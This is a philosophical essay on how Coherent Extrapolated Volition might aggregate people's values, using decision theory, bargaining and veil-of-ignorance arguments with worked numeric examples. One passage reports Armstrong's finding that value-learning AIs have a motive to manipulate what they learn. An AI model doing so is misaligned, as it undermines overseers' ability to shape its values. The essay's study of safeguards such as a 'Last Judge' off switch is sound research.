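Suppose the valley is the only decision, and Ana and Ben care only about which plan a rule would produce. As before, the unweighted sum produces the forest, the Nash product (with the empty valley as the fallback) produces the half-and-half plan, and the sum with Ben's utilities multiplied by ten produces the city. The AI must choose among these three rules by using one of them to score the plan that each would produce.

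| Rule used for the first choice | Score for the unweighted sum | Score for the Nash product | Score for the sum with Ben's utilities × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Nash product | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Sum with Ben's utilities × 10 | 20 | 46 | 61 |

Using any of these rules to choose among them yields the same rule, so asking Ana and Ben which rule they want only confirms the programmers' choice. Yudkowsky anticipates that different starting points may lead to different final rules, each best by its own standard. He is willing to accept any of them as long as the result is a good place to live. Ana and Ben may find that harder to accept, since one starting point leads to the forest and another to the city.

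The starting rule matters less if everyone agrees about which candidate rule is better. In the A, B, C example, when the AI applies a rule to each case separately, each person expects 1 from maximin, 4/3 from the Nash product and 2 from adding the utilities. Whether the AI chooses among these three rules by the total, the product or the lower of the expected utilities, it selects adding the utilities. An AI that starts with maximin therefore replaces it with adding the utilities.

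This agreement disappears if we add a rule that counts Ben's utility four times as much as Ana's. That rule gives Ana 0.5 and Ben 2.5, which scores 0.5 + 4 × 2.5 = 10.5 by its own weights. Adding the utilities equally gives them 2 each, which scores only 2 + 4 × 2 = 10 by those weights, so an AI that starts with the new rule will keep it. Letting people choose the rule can therefore eliminate wasteful rules, but it can't settle the weights without using some to make the choice.

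People might also agree on a rule for reasons unrelated to its results. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI that assumes the other's figure or an average of the two, but they can agree to build one that works out the mass from evidence. The comparison is weaker for Ana and Ben, because no experiment will show whether the valley should be a forest. Arbital also notes that agreement is easier before the AI has produced an answer, but extrapolated people who know everything the AI knows could already work out which plan each rule would lead to.

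A starting rule can also survive because it is hard to remove. Yudkowsky first described an AI whose influence depends on the balance of agreement, which would produce something like political compromise. In a passage he added while finishing the document, he objects that people could hardly get rid of compromise if they had to compromise on how to do it. He instead wants a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the starting rule entirely, and he treats his earlier conditions on coherence and influence as optional additions.

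Yudkowsky gives a related reason for not starting with an AI that grants each person a separate wish. People who begin with a collective process can decide to switch to an individual one. But if each person's volition controls only that person's share, they have no joint process for switching back or for correcting the programmers' rules about how individuals interact. Starting collectively does carry the risk that a majority might overrule a minority, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that his choice is wrong if libertarians are right about coercion.

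### Altruism or settlement

Fairness and avoiding conflict are both reasons to include everyone, but they can require different weights. If CEV is a form of altruism, the AI should help people whether or not they could have obstructed the project. If it is a settlement, people need to get enough from it that they don't obstruct the project, so someone with no power to obstruct it has no bargaining position.

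Arbital uses both kinds of reason. It includes young children and uncontacted tribes partly because ignoring powerless people who are alive would be unkind, and partly because their relatives might take offence. It leaves out animals partly because they aren't sponsoring the project and won't get angry at those who are. A similar reason applies to the dead, who can't complain.

A commenter on Arbital argues that avoiding conflict is a poor reason for equal weights. The natural way to prevent obstruction would be to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect. Equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct. The commenter then imagines someone who becomes dictator of the world and doesn't want to behave badly. They could redistribute everything equally or leave things as they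 are, and people could reasonably object to either. Growth in total wealth might satisfy those who only want comfortable lives. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and those wishes compete for the same resources.

The choice between altruism and settlement also affects how much people's decision theory matters. A settlement must account for whether people would keep to it, so Ben's refusal to accept C matters. An altruistic aggregator can give Ben what he would have received anyway, whether or not he would have kept his side of a bargain. His decision theory then matters only if he has wishes about it. Neither Yudkowsky's proposal nor the Arbital entry states this conclusion, but it follows from the difference between helping people and securing their cooperation.

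Both readings face difficulty if most extrapolated people are cruel. In Arbital's example, 90% of them would allow people to create and hurt artificial beings, as long as they kept their own rights. Fairness to the 90% would conflict with fairness to the victims, and by assumption the 90% had not supported the project or agreed to let it proceed. In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to write in a bill of rights to prevent such results, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong. He allowed only an off switch, perhaps controlled by a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and stop the AI but not change its goals.

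Arbital adds another safeguard. The AI extrapolates the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and they can only approve or reject the result for humanity as a whole. If they reject it, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's volitions nor care about their welfare. If the contributors also reject this second result, the AI shuts down.

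In the first extrapolation, the AI must delete any worry people have about the contributors' vote, so that the vote doesn't have what Arbital calls a "UDT influence" on the result. Otherwise, people who foresaw the vote might choose wishes that the contributors would approve, which would give the contributors more power than a simple veto. The AI therefore ignores one effect of how people decide. The second extrapolation does depend on how people would decide, but it tests whether they would consider others when they had power over them. Being updateless is neither necessary nor sufficient to pass that test.

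## Whether updateless people would set aside their own values

Arbital's second extrapolation leaves out whatever would make a person disregard other people. If updateless reasoning already made people impartial, this step would matter less, because the extrapolated Ana would already want a rule that gives Ben's city as much weight as her forest. Whether updateless reasoning would make people impartial depends on how closely choosing before a coin lands resembles choosing before knowing who one is.

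### Where the analogy fails

| Updateless choice | Veil of ignorance |
|---|---|
| The situation one might be in | The person one might be |
| Prior probability of each situation | Chance of being each person |
| Policy | Social rule |
| One utility function for every situation | A different utility function for each person |

The two set-ups correspond in everything except the utility functions. An updateless Ana picks the policy π with the highest value of

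P(s₁) × U_Ana(π, s₁) + … + P(sₖ) × U_Ana(π, sₖ),

where P(s) is the prior probability of situation s. A chooser behind the veil, with a chance p of being Ana, picks the plan x with the highest value of

p × U_Ana(x) + (1 − p) × U_Ben(x).

Ben's utility function does not appear in Ana's formula, so no change in her prior can give it any weight. If Ana is fond of Ben, U_Ana is higher when he gets what he wants. But then his wants count because of her affection, and they would count for an updateful Ana too.

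Ana may still compromise with Ben for her own reasons. Suppose a fair coin decides which of them controls the valley, and Ben, who can predict her, would share it if he won only if she would have shared it too. As before, a coin toss between forest and city is worth 5.5 to Ana, and the half-and-half plan is worth 6. So if Ana is updateless, she builds the half-and-half plan even after winning the toss, because that policy gives her 6 instead of 1 if she loses. Ben's wishes matter to her only because they determine which deals he would accept, so she would plant the forest if he could never have won.

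To average the two utility functions, Ana would also have to treat Ben's values as values she might have had, and want to satisfy them in that case, whatever they were.

### From charity to the moral law

Scott Alexander (2018) suggests in *The Hour I First Believed*, which he presents as an April Fools' Day speculation, that counterfactual mugging nearly gets us to Rawls's veil of ignorance. In the essay, a poor person tells a rich one that God decided which of them would be rich. Before God decided, the poor person had resolved to be charitable if rich, but only towards someone who would have done the same. People who would pay Omega might also give to the poor person here. Alexander admits that he skips some complications, such as whether the poor person can really predict the rich one's thoughts, and whether the poor person really made the resolution before knowing who was poor.

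The argument is attractive because a policy of giving can raise each person's expected utility. Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their wealth, and each is equally likely to be the one who ends up with 100 while the other has nothing. Without charity, each has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. If the rich one would give away 36, each has an expected utility of ½ × 8 + ½ × 6 = 7.

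This calculation needs only one utility function, because both people want money for themselves. A selfish person who doesn't yet know whether she will be rich can want to be well off in either position. Ana's wish for a forest, by contrast, is about the valley, and she would have it whether she turned out rich or poor. Not knowing her position might make her share her money, but it wouldn't change what she wants for the valley. Alexander doesn't draw this distinction, but his argument works much better for wishes about oneself than for wishes about the world.

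He then considers superintelligent AIs with different goals. Suppose one's goal is to make paperclips and another's is to make thumbtacks, and the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by merging into a successor that pursues the two goals in a 60–40 mix, which he calls a values handshake. Alexander adds that AIs might treat their relative strength as a kind of counterfactual mugging. They would then give weaker parties more weight, so that they do better themselves in the cases where they are weak. The result could be a pact to maximize the total utility of everyone willing to join, which he identifies with the moral law as utilitarians understand it.

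The AIs in this example do have different values, but each is uncertain only about its strength. The paperclip AI still wants paperclips in the case where it is weak, so we can test the proposal on its utility function alone. Suppose shares are proportional to strength, and it has an even chance of being the stronger party, with 60%, or the weaker one, with 40%. If its utility is proportional to its share, its expected utility is 0.5, the same as from a guaranteed equal share. If its utility is the square root of its share, the equal share is slightly better, at 0.707 against 0.704. But if it had the same square-root utility and a 90% chance of being stronger, proportional shares would be worth about 0.76, and it would refuse equal ones. So its generosity to the weak depends on how much it dislikes risk and how likely it was to be weak itself.

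Issawiki's *The Hour I First Believed*, a page of comments on the essay, questions whether the pact should count all superintelligences equally. Some may never have had a chance of being strong, perhaps because their values are very complicated or include preserving resources. It is also unclear which choice people should make behind the veil. Dai used this kind of reasoning to suggest caring less about "astronomical waste", the value lost while the universe's resources go unused. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used it to give more weight to worldviews that focus on the long term, because people neglect them.

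The commenter on Issawiki also doubts that every AI would become updateless. An AI that starts with causal decision theory may improve itself many times without becoming updateless, and the same could be true of people whose volitions are extrapolated. According to *Acausal normalcy*, reasoning about agents one can't affect might only push people a bit further towards values that most of them already accept, such as nonviolence, honesty and charity.

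### Policies that also cover one's values

Another argument for averaging, from an online discussion, starts with a version of updateless decision theory called UDT2. In UDT2, an agent returns to an earlier state of knowledge, briefly searches for the best policy from there, and applies that policy to what it now knows. During the search it has less information but uses its present utility function. The participant who opened the discussion found this suspicious, because an agent that has forgotten who it is should not be sure what it cares about.

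The participant first suggested choosing a policy that takes both the agent's observations and its utility function as inputs. But choosing such a policy means adding up the utilities of agents with different values, and there is no standard method for doing that. The participant then revised the suggestion so that the agent would also return to an earlier set of preferences, including preferences about how its values should change. The agent would then choose both a policy and a way of learning its values. The participant thought this would bring updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory.

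Suppose Ana goes back to a point at which she has a chance p of coming to love forests and otherwise comes to love cities, as Ben does. If she wants to satisfy whichever values she ends up with, a plan x is worth

p × [a × U_Ana(x) + b] + (1 − p) × [c × U_Ben(x) + d].

This has the same form as the formula for Harsanyi's observer. The positive multipliers a and c put the two sets of values on a common scale, while b and d allow for having one set being better in itself.

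But Ana doesn't have to choose one plan for both cases. She can adopt the policy of planting a forest if she comes to love forests and building a city if she comes to love cities. On the original scales and with even odds, this is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8, while planting a forest in both cases is worth only 5.5. The hypotheses in *Geometric UDT* whose utilities depend only on their own world lead to the same kind of policy. Ana has to compromise only if a single plan must serve both sets of values, as when she and Ben are both real and share a valley. She therefore has to think of herself as possibly being either of two people who both exist, not just as someone whose character might have developed differently.

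One participant in the UDT2 discussion objected to the wish itself. An agent could treat "whatever I turn out to value" as its only goal, and the dogs or apples it actually likes as means to that goal, but people don't deliberate this way. Such an agent would also give too much weight to cases where it cared a lot about things that are easy to produce.

The participant who opened the discussion replied that updateless agents already do something similar when they trade. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the lollipop world, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in the paperclip world it is the reverse. An agent's resources make 10 of the easy item or 1 of the hard one. A paperclip maximizer working alone expects ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 paperclips. If it gives its resources to a lollipop maximizer in the lollipop world and receives that agent's resources in the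 paperclip world, it expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 20 = 10. An updateless paperclip maximizer therefore gives away its resources in the lollipop world. But it does this to get more paperclips, and it would have no reason to do so if the lollipop maximizer could not have reciprocated.

The same participant would not defer to every possible set of values. They think it would be "nuts" to hand over one's resources to someone who wanted to maximize pain just because pain is easier to create than pleasure. That seems right, but it means the earlier self is judging between values instead of satisfying them whatever they are.

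People who want to satisfy whatever values they end up with also have a reason to influence those values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who is choosing between jobs as a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values self-direction too much to enjoy police work, but police training would probably make her value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones. If she cares only about how well her job will fit her values, she should join the police, though she doesn't now want to become more conformist. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, finds a similar problem in AIs that learn their values. They have a motive to manipulate what they learn because following their current values conflicts with learning new ones. He describes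 an "indifferent" agent that avoids this problem.

### Preferring to be someone else

To use the formula, Ana must compare being herself with a forest to being Ben with a city. Philosophers and economists call such preferences extended preferences. Some have doubted that such preferences make sense, since Ana could not literally have been Ben. Greaves and Lederman (2016) argue that they do in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*.

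Greaves and Lederman use the example of Makena, who likes meat, and Laurence, who likes fish. An earlier suggestion was to imagine that Makena has amnesia, and ask whether she would rather learn that she is Makena and about to eat meat or Laurence and about to eat fish. This veil of amnesia can't remove all her preferences, because she needs some to answer. Greaves and Lederman think it is also unnecessary, because a sick woman can prefer to be cured while knowing that she won't be, and Makena can likewise prefer being Laurence while knowing that she is Makena. They represent the objects of such preferences as pairs of a possible world and a person in it.

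This seems to repair the analogy. Ana now has a single utility function V, which covers being either person under each plan. If she is updateless and doesn't know who she is, she maximizes

p × V(x, Ana) + (1 − p) × V(x, Ben).

But V(x, Ben) measures how much Ana would like to be Ben under plan x, and updateless decision theory doesn't require her to agree with Ben about that. That requirement comes from Harsanyi's principle of acceptance, which Greaves and Lederman reject for people who are merely consistent and well informed. In their example, Olga values academic life and Neil values banking. Olga might respect a banker's preferences so little that she would rather be an academic who longs to be a banker than a banker who is happy to be one.

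Ana could feel the same way about Ben. Suppose that being Ben is worth 6 to her with the forest, 3 with the half-and-half plan and 1 with the city. If she has even odds of being either person, the forest is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8 to her, the half-and-half plan 4.5 and the city 1. So she still plants the forest, even though she is updateless and doesn't know who she is.

Harsanyi's hope that everyone would make the same comparisons rested on including the causes of people's preferences in the descriptions of their lives. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, explains the mistake with an example about comfort and excitement. Suppose someone's preferences between an amount of comfort c and an amount of excitement e depend on their age t, and follow

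(t/100) × log c + (1 − t/100) × log e.

The formula describes how age affects preferences, and contains no information about whether anyone wants to be old. Let c be 4 and e be 2, and use logarithms to base 2. The formula gives 1.2 at age 20 and 1.8 at age 80. Multiplying it by 100/t doesn't change how a person of any given age ranks comfort and excitement, but the values become 6 at age 20 and 2.25 at age 80, which reverses their order. Similarly, a complete theory of how Ana and Ben came to have their values would not show whether it is better to be Ana or Ben.

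Broome would rather be an academic than a financial adviser, though he knows that as a financial adviser he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now. He doubts that he or an adviser with the opposite preference must be irrational or badly informed. Like Mongin's Londoner and Parisian, they could keep disagreeing however much they knew.

An aggregator that relied on extended preferences would then be open to circular rankings. Suppose Ana and Ben each prefer a good road to a bad one in their own lives, but everyone would rather be Ana with the bad road than Ben with the good one, and would rather be Ben with the bad road than Ana with the good one. If the aggregator follows each person's preferences about their own life and every unanimous preference between lives, it must rank Ana with the good road above Ana with the bad road, Ana with the bad road above Ben with the good road, Ben with the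 good road above Ben with the bad road, and Ben with the bad road above Ana with the good road.

Greaves and Lederman consider two solutions. We could treat one life as better than another only when everyone's idealized preferences agree, but in a large population somebody would almost always disagree, so we could compare very few lives. Or we could idealize people until they all agreed. They dislike this because Robert's idealized preferences could then depend on whether Sarah exists, and because idealizing people so heavily could change their fundamental values. They don't discuss CEV, where the objection about Robert and Sarah is weaker, since Yudkowsky already wants to extrapolate people as if they had grown up together. The objection about changing fundamental values still applies, because Ana may not recognize a volition as hers if it no longer includes caring about forests.

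If people's extended preferences still differ, the aggregator must combine them before using them to combine anything else. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman 2016) shows that this leads to a version of Arrow's impossibility theorem, the result that no method of combining rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up the condition that the ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, Matthew Adler defends extended preferences as a basis for comparing people. But on his account, as Greaves and Lederman describe it, Makena's "preference" for being herself over being Laurence is really a judgement that she is better off. An aggregator that relied on such judgements would need people to agree about well-being, which updatelessness doesn't help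 them do.

Rough agreement on how to compare people's utilities might be enough in some cases. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, proposes a model that ranks some pairs of people's physical and mental states and leaves others unranked. In the valley, if everyone agreed that one unit of Ben's utility was worth between 1.5 and 2.4 units of Ana's, the half-and-half plan would have the highest total throughout that range. If they could agree only on a range from 1 to 3, any of the three plans might have the highest total.

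### Finding a self that doesn't know its values

People sometimes make agreements before they know their own position. One online commenter imagines a selfish society in which every child has a one in ten chance of becoming fabulously rich. At age ten, the children could promise a millionth of any fortune in return for very good health insurance if they don't become rich, and many would accept. But while they don't know whether they will be rich, they already know that they want to be healthy.

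It is harder to find someone who doesn't know their values but can still choose a rule. Going back to an earlier self usually means going back to that self's values. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando can make a binding promise to give 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He now wants the money to go to charity, but expects that after retiring he will prefer to give it to his children. He should make the promise if he judges by his present values, but not if he wants to satisfy his later ones. He chooses in advance in both cases, so doing so doesn't make him neutral between the two sets of values.

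Pettigrew recommends using a weighted average of the values of one's past, present and future selves. In a blog post also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he suggests that a person must take their future selves' values into account but may give their present values a bit more weight. So even within one life, combining values requires common units and weights, and people may reasonably favour the values they have now.

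Preferences about how one's values should change don't remove this partiality. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness but would like to value it slightly less and frivolity slightly more. He has a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he admires, but no similar reason to adopt the values of someone he doesn't admire. Ana's earlier self might likewise have hoped to become more patient or more curious without being willing to satisfy a love of cities.

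She could go back further, to a self with no preferences, but such a self would have no reason to choose one rule over another. If she gave that self a wish to satisfy whatever values it later acquired, she would be adding the premise she was trying to justify. Knowing less also makes it harder to work out a good policy. And somebody has to decide what to forget, presumably using the values they already have.

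Ana can also be updateless about coin tosses without being updateless about her values. Under one online proposal, she would handle uncertainty about her values with a bargain like the one between the rainbow and puppy hypotheses, and be updateless about everything else. A person who is certain of her values would then pay Omega without giving weight to values she might have had.

Even if Ana and Ben each had an earlier self of the right kind, the two selves might not agree. Suppose both wanted to satisfy whatever values they came to have, and both accepted the original utility scales. Ana's earlier self thought she had a 70% chance of coming to love forests and a 30% chance of coming to love cities. If she had to choose one plan for both cases, the forest would be worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 to her, the half-and-half plan 5.4 and the city 2.5. Ben's earlier self thought he had a 20% chance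 of loving forests and an 80% chance of loving cities, so the forest would be worth 2.8 to him, the half-and-half plan 4.4 and the city 5. Ana would still choose the forest and Ben the city.

To agree, they would need to start from the same probabilities as well as the same scales. Growing up together, as CEV assumes, might give them more shared experiences and bring their values closer, but it wouldn't give them a common starting point from which each was equally likely to become Ana or Ben. An aggregator could still evaluate plans from that starting point, but it would have to construct it, because neither Ana nor Ben was ever in that position.

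## Whether the bargain binds once people know everything

Ana and Ben can still be ignorant of facts less personal than their values, such as which decisions the aggregator will face. In the A, B, C example, that ignorance gave both a reason to agree in advance on equal weights, since each then expected 2 instead of the 1 they would get from always taking B. But extrapolation gives people more knowledge, presumably including which choice has arisen, so it removes the ignorance that made the bargain attractive to both.

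Suppose the choice turns out to be between A and B. The agreed rule selects A, which is worth 4 to Ben and 0 to Ana, while B would have been worth 1 to her. The extrapolated Ana knows all this, and the aggregator has to work out whether she still wants the rule applied.

### What the loser endorses

If Ana is updateful and causal, she compares the effects of accepting A with those of holding out for B, and she prefers B. She can agree that the bargain was good beforehand, and that she would have signed a binding contract if someone had offered one. She would also keep her word if breaking it would hurt her later, but in this example it wouldn't.

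An updateful evidential Ana also considers that her accepting A may be good evidence that Ben would have accepted C. But she knows that C is not on offer, so this evidence gives her no reason to accept A, and she too prefers B. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reaches the same verdicts for counterfactual mugging, where an agent that knows how the coin has landed keeps its money under either theory.

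Evidential reasoning can help if both cases occur somewhere. Suppose the aggregator faces both choices, in places too far apart to affect each other. Ana can veto A in the first place, Ben can veto C in the second, and each cares about what happens in both. Accepting A costs Ana 1, and she gains 3 if Ben accepts C. If her accepting A raises the probability she gives to Ben accepting C by d, then accepting is worth 3d − 1 to her, so she accepts if d is above 1/3. This is close to the reasoning of Treutlein's distant cooperators, though applying it to Ana and Ben is an inference. The reasoning fails if Ana cares only about her own surroundings, because C would then benefit someone else in the other place, not her.

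An updateless Ana judges the policy of accepting A by her prior, which gives each case a probability of one half. Her expected loss from the policy is ½ × 1 and her expected gain is ½ × 3 × d, where d is now the extent to which Ben's acceptance of C depends on her policy. She accepts if d is above 1/3, the same threshold as before, but the other case doesn't have to occur. If the choice between A and B had a prior probability of 90%, her expected loss would be 0.9 and her expected gain at most 0.3, so she would refuse even if Ben's policy always matched hers.

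| Ana's decision theory | Only the choice between A and B arises | Both choices arise, in different places |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful and causal | Refuses A | Refuses A |
| Updateful and evidential | Refuses A | Accepts A if her choice is strong enough evidence of Ben's |
| Updateless, with even odds | Accepts A if Ben's policy depends enough on hers | Accepts A on the same condition |

Demski and colleagues remark that one can think of UDT as utilitarian welfare maximization applied to one's possible selves. The Ana who faces A and B gives something up for the Ana who might have faced B and C. But both Anas have the same utility function, so an agent can be a utilitarian in this sense without giving any weight to Ben.

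### The charge of foolish consistency

People argued about this in 2010 in the comments under Armstrong's post on fixed weights. His example was a game in which two players could take €1 and €3, €2 each, or €3 and €1. One player would also have the option of taking an aircraft carrier and leaving the other with nothing, but they didn't yet know which player it would be. If they wait until they know, the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the best they could get, gives that player a 50% chance of the carrier and the other a 50% chance of €3. Before they know, this is worth a quarter of a carrier plus €0.75 to each in expectation. If they agree in advance that whoever has the option takes it, each expects half a carrier.

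A critic replied that this revealed no fault in bargaining late, because each bargain is Pareto optimal given what the players know when they make it, and their knowledge changes between bargains. Armstrong answered that any rule that is Pareto optimal in advance makes the players dynamically consistent, meaning that they later carry out the plan they first judged best. The critic found this obvious but suspect, and compared the players to a traveller who gets furthest by never changing direction, but who should turn on learning that the road no longer leads where they want to go. Refusing to turn looked to the critic like foolish consistency.

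The same critic argued for holding people to the bargain, since consistent players can still use new information to find better ways of raising the agreed total, though they may not change what they count as fair. But the critic also argued that people invented fairness so that those with different aims could cooperate. If new information leaves one of them with no reason to cooperate except a promise made in ignorance, perhaps they should strike a new bargain.

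The charge of foolishness is most convincing when people learn that an option is better or worse than they thought. But Ana always knew that A was worth 0 to her, and the bargain already specified what to do if A and B were the options. She has learned only that she is on the losing side, like someone who paid for fire insurance and had no fire. However, an insurer collects the premium before anyone knows whose house will burn, whereas Ana has to accept her loss afterwards. The critic compared such promises to IOUs, which people can trade like money. An IOU has value only if its writer will honour it, so the comparison doesn't settle whether the bargain binds.

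Another participant thought that two updateless players could agree to let one of them have the carrier even in a single game whose rules they already knew. Each would give the world in which the other had received the offer as much prior weight as the actual one. Armstrong agreed. If this is right, extrapolated people don't need to have ever been ignorant, but they need a prior that treats the two worlds as equally likely.

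The critic also noted that fixing the weights before the toss and sticking to them is roughly what Rawls recommends with his veil of ignorance, though the only thing these players don't know is their positions, since both want the carrier.

### Efficiency before and after

Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compare six concepts of efficiency. One can judge people's welfare before they learn their private information (ex ante), after each has learned their own (interim), or after everything is known (ex post), in each case either taking account of people's incentives to lie or ignoring them.

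Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information*, prove a result like Armstrong's for any finite number of people, states and actions. They contrast it with efficiency judged once people know everything, which requires only some set of positive weights in each state and allows the weights to differ between states.

They also derive a limit on lotteries. Apart from coincidences in the payoffs, an outcome can be efficient in advance only if the number of actions it uses, added up over all cases, is less than the number of people plus the number of cases. With two people and two cases, the total must be below 4. Applying the Nash product to each case separately uses A and B in the first case and B and C in the second, for a total of 4, and it does waste possible gains. A lottery between two actions can be best only if they tie. A and B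 tie only if Ben's utility counts a third as much as Ana's, and B and C tie only if it counts three times as much, so no single weight makes both lotteries best. Giving the loser a fair chance in every case is therefore usually wasteful in advance.

A is Pareto optimal afterwards as well as in advance, because even once everyone knows that the choice is between A and B, any alternative that is better for Ana is worse for Ben. Ana therefore has no grounds to call A inefficient, and whether the bargain survives depends on who has the power to reopen it. Holmstrom and Myerson call a rule durable if people would never vote unanimously to replace it with an alternative, whatever each of them privately knows. Ana's bargain with Ben survives by that standard, because Ben would vote against replacing A, but it would not survive if a single refusal were enough to block A.

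Holmstrom and Myerson give an example of an efficient rule that people with private information might unanimously reject. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, explains how an efficient plan can leave both sides with regrets. A seller values an object at $0 or $80, a buyer values it at $20 or $100, and each knows only their own value. All the values are equally likely. Suppose a mediator recommends trade whenever both would gain, at a price halfway between the values they report. A seller who values the object at $0 then expects a profit of $30 from reporting honestly and $45 from claiming to value it at $80.

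To keep both traders honest, the mediator must sometimes recommend no trade when one is eager and the other is not. Even under the best plan that treats the two alike, the mediator prevents a mutually beneficial trade one time in twelve. Both traders would then like to ignore the recommendation, but if they could, eager traders would again have a reason to lie. As *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) points out, players who foresee a reason to renegotiate an inefficient arrangement may reject it at the start. An aggregator that already knows everyone's volition doesn't need to reward honesty, so it can avoid these losses. It can't avoid Ana's loss this way, because Ben gains from it.

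Timing also affects what fairness can require. *Egalitarianism under Incomplete Information* (de Clippel 2010) considers the principle that nobody should become worse off when a group gains new options. If people can compensate one another with money, this principle is compatible with efficiency when they choose before learning their private information, but not when they choose afterwards. The paper also finds that, for each problem, exactly one rescaling of people's utilities makes an egalitarian rule applied afterwards agree with a utilitarian rule applied in advance. The outcome both rules then select maximizes a Nash product with a separate factor for each thing a person might privately know.

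We can apply a similar product to the A, B, C example, although there everyone learns which case has arisen. Ana then counts as one party when she faces A and B and as another when she faces B and C. The product splits into one factor for each case, so it gives the same result as bargaining late. Protecting every later version of Ana and Ben therefore leaves each of them expecting 4/3, a third less than they would expect from the bargain in advance.

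### Asking for another toss

In a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008), the economist Ken Binmore examines what happens when nobody can enforce an agreement reached behind the veil. His two citizens, Adam and Eve, bargain as if each were equally likely to turn out to be Adam or Eve. They use the Nash bargaining solution, and if they fail to agree, they live without a social contract. In the case relevant here, they also agree on how to compare Adam's utility with Eve's.

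Binmore first gives the bargainers a philosopher-king, a benign ruler with no aims of his own who enforces whatever they agree. They then choose the social contract with the highest weighted sum of utilities, as Harsanyi thought they would. Next, Binmore removes the king. An imaginary coin has decided who is Adam and who is Eve, and whoever does badly can ask why they shouldn't toss it again. An agreement therefore holds only if it gives each bargainer the same payoff whichever person they turn out to be. The best of these agreements follows an egalitarian rule, maximizing the smaller of the two weighted gains over the fallback.

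The valley example shows how much people can lose when they can't enforce the bargain. We use the original utilities as the common scale and add a plan, with rather more city than forest, that is worth 4.5 to each person. If Ana and Ben can bind themselves, they choose the forest, which is worth 5.5 to someone with an even chance of being either. But whoever turns out to be Ben gets only 1 and asks for another toss. Without enforcement, they therefore choose the new plan, the only available one that is equally good for both, and expect 4.5. The same thing happens in the A, B, C example if we apply Binmore's argument to the two cases instead of the two identities. Only the policy of always taking B leaves nobody wishing for the other case, and it gives each person 1 instead of 2.

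Binmore regards this as a defence of Rawls that doesn't need maximin, but says it has a serious drawback, which is that it assumes people have no natural duties, including any duty to honour hypothetical agreements. He also assumes that a loser's dissatisfaction is enough to undo the agreement. That may be true of citizens who can withdraw their cooperation, but it is less plausible for people who depend on a powerful AI.

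Rawls's own worry, which he called the strains of commitment, is less extreme. Waldron (2015), in *The strains of commitment*, quotes him as saying that the parties "cannot enter into agreements that may have consequences they cannot accept". They must be able to keep an agreement even if the worst happens. Waldron adds that, on some readings, this requirement is central to Rawls's case against maximizing average utility, which might leave some people greatly deprived. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Strains of commitment*, note that Rawls's parties commit the people they represent permanently, so nobody can plan on renegotiating later.

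Binmore excludes any agreement that the loser would want to reopen, whereas Rawls excludes only those that the loser could hardly bear to keep. We can't tell from the utilities whether Ana's 0 is bearable, because the zero of her scale is arbitrary. A could mean a dull view from her window or the loss of her freedom. An aggregator that accounted for the strains of commitment would need a measure of hardship, which utility functions don't provide.

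Rawls also expects people to have a motive for keeping fair agreements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his citizens have a sense of justice, a normally effective desire to do what justice requires for its own sake. Someone who breaks fair terms to get ahead is unreasonable in Rawls's view, but not necessarily irrational. An updateful Ana with such a desire might accept A, because getting B by going back on the deal would be worth less than 0 to her. She would then keep the bargain because of her values rather than her decision theory, and a correct extrapolation of her volition would already include this desire.

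### How far back to go

Extrapolation may also give updateless people reasons to distrust their prior. Ana and Ben may not have thought of some kinds of decision when they made their bargain. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) call an agent closed-minded if it keeps to its plan after discovering such possibilities. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start, given the possibilities it now knows about, and follows the policy that is best under that prior. It still doesn't update in the ordinary way on what it observes.

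In one example, Alice plays a game of Chicken in which she can dare or swerve, and her opponent moves first after predicting her policy. A normal opponent swerves if Alice would dare regardless, and dares if she would swerve in response. Alice therefore plans always to dare. Then her opponent dares, and she realizes for the first time that some opponents are crazy and dare whatever she does. Against a crazy opponent, she gets −10 if she dares and −1 if she swerves. If she gives crazy opponents a probability of one half in her revised prior, always daring has an expected payoff of −5, and swerving when the opponent dares has an expected payoff of −1. An open-minded Alice therefore swerves, as she would for any probability above 10%.

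This makes Alice exploitable. A normal opponent who foresees her change of mind will dare in order to bring crazy opponents to her attention, and she will lose 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always avoid such exploitation and also be optimal by the revised prior. They prefer optimality, since an Alice who refuses to reconsider will crash into the crazy opponents. Exploitation may be less of a problem for extrapolated people, because if the aggregator reveals every possibility to both Ana and Ben, Ben can't gain by choosing which ones to mention.

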